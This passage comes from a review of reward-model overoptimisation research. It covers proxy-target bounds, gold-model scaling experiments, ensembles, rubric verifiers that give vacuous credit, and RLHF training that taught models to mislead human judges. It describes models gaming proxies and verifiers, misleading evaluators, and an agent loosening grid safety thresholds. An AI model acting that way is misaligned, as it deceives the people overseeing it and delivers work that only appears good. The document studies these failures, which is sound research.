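Suppose that the proxy correlates 0.6 with the target and divides the old situations into a good half and a bad half. A policy that visits each situation in the good half twice as often and never visits the bad half gains one standard deviation on the proxy. The earlier bound guarantees a target gain of at least 0.33, while the new one guarantees at least 0.6, which is exactly what the policy achieves. However, the new bound doesn't guarantee an improvement in any additional cases, because both bounds become positive at the same point.

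Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on five simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, watering tomatoes and training a language model. In the pandemic task, the proxy left out a political cost that the target included. Their method had better worst-case results than the earlier one, as expected of a method that optimises the worst case, but on the actual targets it was only competitive. Stronger evidence comes from a further test on the traffic and pandemic tasks, in which they drew 1,000 possible targets at each of several correlation levels. Their method had the highest average and lowest variance across a wide range of correlations.

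Both methods are harder to apply than one would expect from the bounds. They use a neural network to estimate how much the visits have changed. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method trained this network too little, so its policies still visited situations that the reference policy never visited. Training the network for longer reduced the problem. The designer also needs a value for the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the value that worked best on the true target, which designers can't do when they don't know the target. Liu and colleagues picked the value with the best worst-case result, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose.

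### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues make the much more ambitious claim that, under the conditions they assume, a capable agent optimising almost any fixed objective that rewards outcomes will cause catastrophe on average. Their argument starts by comparing two kinds of ignorance.

An *uninformed policy* contains no information about the environment or what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. Marklund and colleagues write V₀ for the best average result such a policy can achieve, and think of it as the status quo.

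An *uninformed reward function* also contains no information, but a capable agent pursues it with full knowledge of the environment. A superintelligent robot whose rewards came from an untrained network would competently rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary objective. V̄ is the best average result in this case. Marklund and colleagues have in mind situations where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is far above it, on a scale where the designer's reward runs from −1 to 1. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ and V₀.

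They then ask how many bits of information about the target the proxy must contain to keep the average result above the threshold. The answer is at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right).$$

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the designer's reward when the agent pursues the best uninformed reward function. The KL divergence is between two biased coins that land heads with the probabilities shown, and it roughly measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The attainability, p, is the chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome. If some outcomes are more attainable than others, p is the chance for the most attainable one.

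Low attainability raises the requirement because the designer specifies the objective without knowing which outcomes will be possible. It is like recommending restaurants to a friend without knowing which are open. If only one in a million is open, the friend can expect to go through about a million names before finding an open one, and all of them need to be good.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001. The KL factor is then about 4 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits; if it is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion. Asking a person which of two outcomes they prefer yields at most one bit, so getting 4 billion bits would require billions of comparisons, unless the designer had another source of information, such as written descriptions of what people value.

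Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of safe outcomes. But the theorem depends on how many bits it takes to pick out *some* safe record, not one particular record. That takes only about 10 bits if one record in a thousand is safe, and it takes terabytes only if safe records are almost unimaginably rare.

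### Which premises to question

The theorem assumes that the designer's rewards for different outcomes are independent and identically distributed. Learning that a blackout in Leeds is bad would then give no information about whether a blackout in York is bad. Marklund and colleagues recognise that this is unrealistic and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Every outcome in a group has the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a group.

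They argue that grouping doesn't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. This step is open to question. Suppose a group contains ten million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the group's chance is still one in a million, and the requirement in the example stays at 4 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the agent can almost certainly reach at least one, and the requirement falls to 4 bits. A broad group such as "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt" seems attainable in most environments an electricity company might face.

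A defender could reply that the second theorem gives the agent too much help by assuming that it knows where each group ends. Marklund and colleagues' electricity agent kept the grid running by loosening its safety thresholds. Its designers would have needed an objective that put this outcome in a different group from a well-run grid, and most of the information may be needed to draw such boundaries.

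Both theorems assume that the target is independent of what is attainable, which critics can also question. People form their preferences in the world they live in, and that world can provide many of the things they want. If so, attainable outcomes are more likely to be good than the theorems imply.

The low value of V̄ is also an assumption, supported by the story about the robot. A robot that gets its highest reward from a certain camera image might simply hold a picture in front of its camera. Whether it would then leave people alone depends on further assumptions, such as whether seizing resources to guard the picture would make its reward more secure.

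Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited capability can be beneficial. They add a penalty that keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies, and they assume that some of these policies turn out better than others. Then, however few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure give an average result better than V₀. The proxy in the proof is a faint copy of the target plus independent noise. A little optimisation makes better policies slightly more likely before the agent can exploit the noise much. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is, and it applies to a well-chosen proxy, which may not be the one the designer has.

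### Some pair, the best policy or the average

These results quantify over different things, so a proxy can fail by one standard and pass by another. The table applies them to the cleaning robot whose proxy gives the kitchen a weight of 0.99.

| What the result concerns | Where it appears | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Some pair of policies | Skalse and colleagues; *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* | A reversal exists, but it costs at most 0.01 points |
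| The policies along one optimisation path | Karwowski and colleagues' geometry | The target rises all the way |
| The policy that is optimal for the proxy | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell; Laidlaw and colleagues' definition | The robot cleans every room |
| An average over environments | Karwowski and colleagues' experiments; Marklund and colleagues | One robot in one house cannot settle it |

Results about pairs of policies apply almost everywhere because they require only a single reversal of any size. Results about the optimal policy need conditions on the objective and the constraints, and they are informative only if the optimiser gets close to the optimum. Estimating how likely failure is requires averaging over environments and proxies, and the estimate depends on which ones are included. Karwowski and colleagues generated environments and proxies at random, and Marklund and colleagues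 assumed a distribution with convenient independence properties, so neither result is based on a sample of the proxies that people use.

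## Experiments: language models trained against learned reward models

The theorems leave open how the errors of real reward models relate to quality. To find out, researchers have to measure the target at each level of optimisation pressure. For language models, the target is usually what people would prefer, and collecting enough human judgements for every level is expensive. Most experiments therefore use a stronger model in place of people.

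### A gold model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, established this design. The target was the score from a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), called the gold model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of the resulting labels. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

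The experiments applied optimisation pressure in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling with up to 60,000 draws, and the other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself to earn higher proxy scores. Under both, the average gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy picked the best of ten answers, it chose "A sponge". Its pick from 100 answers was a description of a tornado. Between the two picks, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

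### Where the curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the average gold score, counted from zero at the start. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the optimiser. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance, α/2β, as the maximum score.) The gold score returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times the KL divergence. If the peak comes at 4 nats, or about 150 draws, the return to the start comes at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws, which few people would ever make.

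For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals βd, and returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Reinforcement learning can cover such distances much more easily, because each update builds on the one before.

The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data from up to 1,000 draws (6 nats), and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 draws (10 nats). But neither formula can hold everywhere. The reinforcement learning curve is infinitely steep at the start. The best-of-n curve eventually falls without limit, although the average gold score can't drop below that of the worst answer the model would give.

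### What moved the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. Under reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy, and β shrank as the proxy grew. Small changes in β have a large effect on where the gold score peaks and how high. For example, if α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises it from 1.4 to 1.8.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, whereas training once on 8,000 different ones did.

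Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started at a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. This is decent evidence against a strong effect of policy size on overoptimisation in their setting, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

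A KL penalty did not measurably change the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, and stopping training early would have had the same effect. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement. Its gold score peaked at a higher KL divergence and reached a higher value. A safe KL limit in nats for one optimiser therefore can't be carried over to the other.

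### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods train a language model without a reward model, using pairs of answers that people have compared to directly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They used models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

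Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Many of the runs that could move furthest did best after only a quarter of the data. So win rates can fall this way even without a separate reward model acting as the proxy.

Rafailov and colleagues explain this with an example. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The training objective is satisfied if A and B are equally likely. A model can satisfy it by splitting its answers evenly between A and B, but also by almost always answering C, however bad C is.

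The smallest model's performance declined almost immediately, while the largest model, trained with IPO, showed little or no overoptimisation. In these methods one network acts as both policy and proxy, so a larger policy also means a larger proxy, and larger proxies had already proved more robust. The result therefore need not conflict with the earlier finding about policy size.

### Combining several reward models

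If reward models make different mistakes, a developer could train several and distrust answers on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model design with groups of five proxies that had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, they also flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

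The method of combining the proxies' scores can change which answer is chosen. Suppose four proxies give an answer 1 point and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6, while all five give another answer 1.5. Averaging picks the first answer, with a mean of 2 against 1.5. Taking the lowest score picks the second, as does subtracting a large enough penalty for disagreement from the mean.

Coste and colleagues saw no reversal with either of these cautious rules under best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, or 8.4 nats. Averaging did lead to a reversal when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty removed it. Removing it with a single proxy required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

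Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They trained reward models mainly on human preferences and varied the random seed for both pretraining (the long first stage in which a network learns from general text) and the final stage. Reward models that scored almost equally well on familiar data often disagreed about new answers. Two models with different pretraining chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Groups of reward models with different pretraining were therefore more robust than groups with the same pretraining.

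Even in these groups, the reward models shared some errors. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy became too brief, those trained for overall quality became too wordy, and assistants overused stock answer formats. A bigger group wouldn't fix this. If each proxy has an independent error with variance s² and a shared error with variance c, the mean of k proxies has an error variance of c + s²/k, so averaging five proxies removes 80% of the independent part and none of the shared part. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as the group grows, the trained policy converges to the one that suits the average reward model, including its biases.

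### Updating the proxy

More recent work has focused on the proxy in these experiments staying fixed while the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data, because the reward model was trained on answers unlike those the policy now gives. Its method makes the reward model more accurate on the current policy's answers without collecting new data. In an illustrative task, standard training plateaued while the corrected version kept improving.

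A more direct solution is to collect fresh comparisons and retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this would help. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, every stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

$$d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k),$$

so retraining adds βd log k. The benefit diminishes, since going from one stage to two adds 0.69βd and going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same throughout.

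Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of retraining against a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third. Training each new proxy on all the comparisons so far worked much better than training it on the latest batch alone. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method.

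In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update part of the reward model at every training step, using the policy's internal activations as an extra input. This raised win rates by 5 to 8 percentage points on a standard test of chat answers. The method can help the proxy adapt as the policy changes, but because it works without new human labels, it can't supply missing information about what people want.

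### How far more comparisons help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy picks a suitable answer without knowing anything about quality. An informed policy can also use M comparisons between pairs of answers, and it may move at most K nats from the starting policy. They prove that its average gain is at most

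$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

K limits the gain because, for normally distributed variables, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M limits the possible gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of those suit the prompt. Nothing distinguishes the remaining answers from one another, so choosing among them gains nothing on average. At best, one can pick the highest of roughly 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum of N such draws is at most σ√(2 log N).

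Suppose every answer suits every prompt, so that p = 1, and K is not the tighter limit. With 600 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 7.1 and the ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations. With 500 times as many comparisons (300,000), the ceiling is 5.2, which is 37% higher. The formula also suggests how far to optimise, because with 600 comparisons, moving more than 7.1 nats from the starting policy can't raise the ceiling.

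Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern held for the larger proxies, for an idealised form of KL-penalised training, and for preference noise that changed a third of the labels.

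This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A line in log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The team also increased the data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The gains may therefore come from more varied prompts as much as from more comparisons.

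The theory also assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset, whereas every test prompt in the experiment was new, so the proxies improved the results only because they could generalise. The parameter p is a rough substitute for that ability, and nobody has measured it. The figures for p = 1 can't describe these models, because 8,192 draws amount to 8 nats and the limit from K would then be the tighter one from about 1,500 comparisons onwards, but the measured peaks kept rising well beyond that.

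### Why the starting policy matters

The bound describes the best case, in which extra optimisation eventually stops helping. It doesn't rule out the target falling when the proxy is bad. But if the proxy scores each answer by its posterior mean, the target never falls as K increases, and it levels off. Marklund and colleagues predict catastrophe from a similar set-up, in which an agent also picks from a huge set of options using limited information about what is good.

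The two models make different assumptions about the starting point. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the starting policy is no better than an average option. If the comparisons turn out to be useless, the optimiser picks an average option and nothing is lost. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the starting policy is much better than an average reachable outcome, so an optimiser with too little information gives up a good position for something close to average. In both cases,

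$$\text{change in target} = \text{average option} + \text{gain from information} - \text{starting level}.$$

Suppose the average option is worth 0 and the standard deviation is 1. With p = 1, an optimiser that relies only on 600 comparisons can reach 3.8 at best, which is a large gain for someone who starts at 0 but a loss of at least 1.2 for someone who starts at 5. If p is one in a million, the same comparisons support a gain of only 0.05, so full optimisation is harmful from almost any starting point above 0. Marklund and colleagues assume that any particular outcome is very unlikely to be attainable, which has much the same effect as a tiny p.

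Best-of-n is close to the first model. It chooses from the policy's own answers, whose average quality is the starting level, so it can end up below that level only if the answers the proxy scores highest are worse than average. Reinforcement learning can eventually produce text that the starting policy would almost never write. Most possible strings of words are gibberish, so a trained language model starts far above the average of everything it could be made to write. Staying close to the starting policy preserves the knowledge that went into it, which the proxy may not reflect.

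### Late reversals, and runs without one

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" because the reward is a learned model. That is reasonable if it means that a learned reward model will always have exploitable errors. The experiments give less support to the reading that training will always make the target fall. Coste and colleagues' cautious groups showed no reversal by 8.4 nats, and Rafailov and colleagues' largest model barely showed one with IPO.

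Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies of up to 8 billion parameters to write stories. The proxies were language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that compared two stories and picked the better one. The gold model was a judge of 32 billion parameters. They rated each policy on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

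The six best combinations of policy and proxy all reached their highest gold rating in the last tenth of a run of about 460 steps, although runs that peak late are also more likely to be among the best. Policies finished an average of 60 points below their peak when the proxies gave only a verdict, and 130 points below when the proxies wrote out their reasoning first. Some of this drop is an artefact, because the highest of 47 noisy ratings tends to be inflated by noise.

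Loosening the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point also raised the gold rating. The loosest setting tested peaked above 1,100 points, while one 50 times as tight stayed below 400. A developer who chose the tight setting for fear of a reversal would have lost most of the available improvement.

Some scores also clearly reversed, including that of one policy trained with a reasoning proxy, which fell from 803 points to 501. With these proxies, the largest policy peaked earliest, at around step 130, while the two smallest peaked near the end of training. Gao and colleagues found no such effect of size, but they measured optimisation by KL divergence and Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, so the larger policy may have moved further from its starting point with each step.

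The reasoning proxies had been more accurate than the others in advance tests on human-written stories, but they produced the lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Ordinary accuracy tests may therefore be of little use in predicting which proxy will remain reliable under optimisation.

### What gold-model experiments can establish

These experiments have a major advantage over lists of anecdotes because researchers record the runs that went well along with those that didn't. They can also change one feature at a time, such as the size of the proxy. There is therefore good evidence that larger proxies and more data help, at least when the proxy stays fixed during training and for the kinds of prompt researchers have tried.

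Those prompts mostly ask for a single answer, a summary or a story, so the worst outcome is a bad piece of text. Such an experiment can't show how much damage an agent would do if it could change the world around it.

A deeper problem is that the target is itself a model, the gold model. In the sponge riddle, the best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than "A sponge". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want.

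Using a learned gold model to measure quality can bias the results in either direction. The proxies are trained on the gold model's labels and often belong to the same family of models, so an error they share with it counts as a success. Heavily optimised answers may also be unlike anything in the gold model's training data, so a fall in its score could reflect its own error rather than a fall in quality.

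Raychev and colleagues' gold model agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but nobody checked it against people on the optimised stories. In one of the combinations they examined, 94% of the stories at the peak gold rating began with the same line. For two of the combinations, they also had a different model compare stories from proxies with and without reasoning, each at its peak. Based on the gold ratings, the proxies without reasoning should have won about 70% of comparisons in one combination and 80% in the other. They won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40.

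## Experiments: grading by rubric and by human raters

A learned reward model gives each answer a single score, and it is hard to tell what earned it. Many developers now use rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. Each point of a rubric score belongs to a stated criterion, so researchers can see more easily where this proxy goes wrong.

### How rubric rewards work

A rubric for a medical question might give 3 points for naming the right diagnosis, 2 for advising an urgent scan and 1 for mentioning the usual treatment. A verifier, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the share of points earned, so an answer that omits only the scan gets 4/6, or 0.67. Some criteria describe faults, and an answer earns those points by avoiding them.

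This proxy can fail because the verifier credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

### When the verifier is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then graded answers from each stage of training with the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited and calculated the share, weighted by points, that all three panel models rejected.

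With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The team repeated the weak-verifier medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share again rose by about 25 percentage points, although the panel scored the larger policies higher.

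The starting level of 39% is mostly ordinary error. In untrained medical answers, about 10% of the weak verifier's judgements were false credits. The panel gave those answers only about 29% of the available points, so roughly a third of the verifier's credits were false before training. Training accounts for the rise to 65%. By the same rough calculation, about 16% of the strong verifier's credits were false at the start, so there is little sign that training exploited that verifier in medicine.

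The weak verifier's errors led to a mild reversal. The panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper gives a quarter, which doesn't match its figures). With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

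Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. In all four runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The weak verifier's score kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show when to stop training.

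The weak and strong verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the verifier treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. In the rest, it accepted a related claim or a mention of the general topic.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) use the term "vacuous credit" for credit given when the required content is missing altogether. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The verifier gives credit to an answer that notes that guidelines vary by region but doesn't ask where the patient lives.

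To see how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Incomplete deletions could have inflated the 82.0% and 69.8% figures. Even so, deleting the required content had little effect on whether GPT-4o-mini gave credit.

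### When the rubric is incomplete

Even a perfect verifier can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore asked their panel of three judges to compare the trained model with its base model, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the base model on 78.4%.

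During training, the model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. On a seven-point scale, the judges without a rubric rated the longer answers 1.1 points higher for completeness but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 9% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. The result resembles the recommender that sacrificed diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement, and the limited resource here is the reader's time.

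How much worse the answers became depends on what the reader wants. When judging without a rubric, the judges were told to prefer a short, fully accurate answer to a long one with several errors, a preference that the rubrics mostly lacked. Answers that met more of the presence criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false was no higher. A doctor who wants a list of every possibility might still prefer the longer answers.

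On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original questions. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics can't explain this difference because they weren't used in training or in these ratings. A better test would be to add criteria for errors and padding, then retrain.

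Even with the incomplete rubrics, switching from the weak verifier to the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even the better science model won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the base model. Verifier quality and rubric completeness are therefore separate conditions, and a developer who improves one still has to check the other.

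### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make imperfect rubrics harder to exploit. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to questions from other datasets. For the largest medical model, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from the stronger judge fell by about 22 points from a peak of 67.5%.

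Their remedy is to ignore a random part of the rubric at each training step. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 10 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both leads average 5 points. The first lead is always either 10 or 0, however, while the second is usually between 3 and 7. In general, if each criterion drops out independently with probability f and the answer leads by $l_k$ points on criterion k, the variance of the lead is

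$$f(1-f)\sum_k l_k^2,$$

which is 25 for the first answer and 2.5 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy only one criterion, but they present the idea as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

Hiding about half the criteria raised the largest model's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores changed much less, so the main benefit was a smaller decline after the peak. Stopping training at the peak would have worked better still, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much.

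Hiding 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than hiding none. Hiding similar criteria together worked better than hiding each independently, because a near-duplicate left visible can keep rewarding the same trick. A rival method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the model's answers, did worse than no intervention.

These results come from one run per condition. Every late science answer from the largest model without dropout reached the length limit, so unfinished answers may explain part of the 22-point fall.

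### Accuracy among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how much errors near the top of the ranking matter in ideal KL-penalised training, with quality and proxy score both expressed as ranks from 0 to 1. Let q(u) be the true rank of the answer that the proxy places at rank u. The trained policy's average quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{\lambda u}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{\lambda u}\,du},$$

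where λ grows as the penalty weakens. The KL divergence depends only on λ, so we can compare different proxies at the same distance from the starting policy.

Suppose Proxy A reverses the order of the best 10% of answers and ranks everything else correctly. Proxy B ranks the best 10% correctly and reverses the order of the other 90%.

| KL divergence (nats) | Perfect proxy | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
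| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 2.7 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Proxy A orders 99% of answer pairs correctly and Proxy B only 19%, yet Proxy B gives better results under strong optimisation, so average accuracy can be very misleading. But Proxy A's mistakes do limited harm, because the answers it ranks highest are all good. Vacuous credit could do more harm by giving top scores to poor answers.

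In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics, compared pairs of excellent answers and added criteria to distinguish them. After four comparisons, the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1's own preferences rose from 40.3% to 49.2% for pairs of good answers (with ties counted as errors), but only from 66.2% to 68.9% for pairs of weaker ones. In long training runs, the performance of policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and declined quickly. Refining the rubrics using several varied pairs of answers delayed the decline until late in training.

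One result fits the theory less well. The best policies came from rubrics refined on a more varied set of excellent answers, but those rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 47.9% of the good pairs. The difference from 49.2% could be chance, or it could mean that rubrics need to handle a wide range of answers, which a test on one model's answers would not measure.

### A proxy that ignores correctness

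The rubrics above all gave some credit for substance, but the proxy in *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) gave none. It rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of its responses to yes-or-no legal questions. On a test of 84 questions, accuracy was 50% after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45. On a test of 320 questions, accuracy fell from 50% before training to 7% at the end.

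The share of responses with a clear yes or no fell from 90% to 11%. Sahoo and Shenk had told the model to put its answer last, and they cut responses off at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The proxy rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, so long responses were cut off before they reached the answer.

Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that a higher limit might restore many of the answers. When the trained model answered, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but it answered only about 35 times. The experiment clearly shows an almost immediate reversal, but it provides little evidence about whether the model's legal reasoning changed or about how proxies that reward correct answers would behave.

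### People as judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether training a model to win human approval makes its mistakes harder for people to spot. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The story model's reward came from models trained on human judgements. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly used simple tests to check programs.

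They then recruited 35 people to judge the story answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The target was correctness, which the team determined from untimed readers' answers for the stories and full sets of tests for the programs.

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers that people approved | Evaluators' error rate |
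|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but people got worse at noticing mistakes, which is worrying. In the second setting, they did worse than chance.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that flaws in the set-up caused much of this. The code cut each story so short that, in 86–88% of examples, the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models were not given the story. Training could therefore reward a convincing argument but had almost no way to reward a correct answer.

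Chandna and colleagues reran the first setting with a newer language model and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the missing text, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full story therefore explains most of the improvement. The slight fall in accuracy in their rerun of the original set-up must also have depended on something else.

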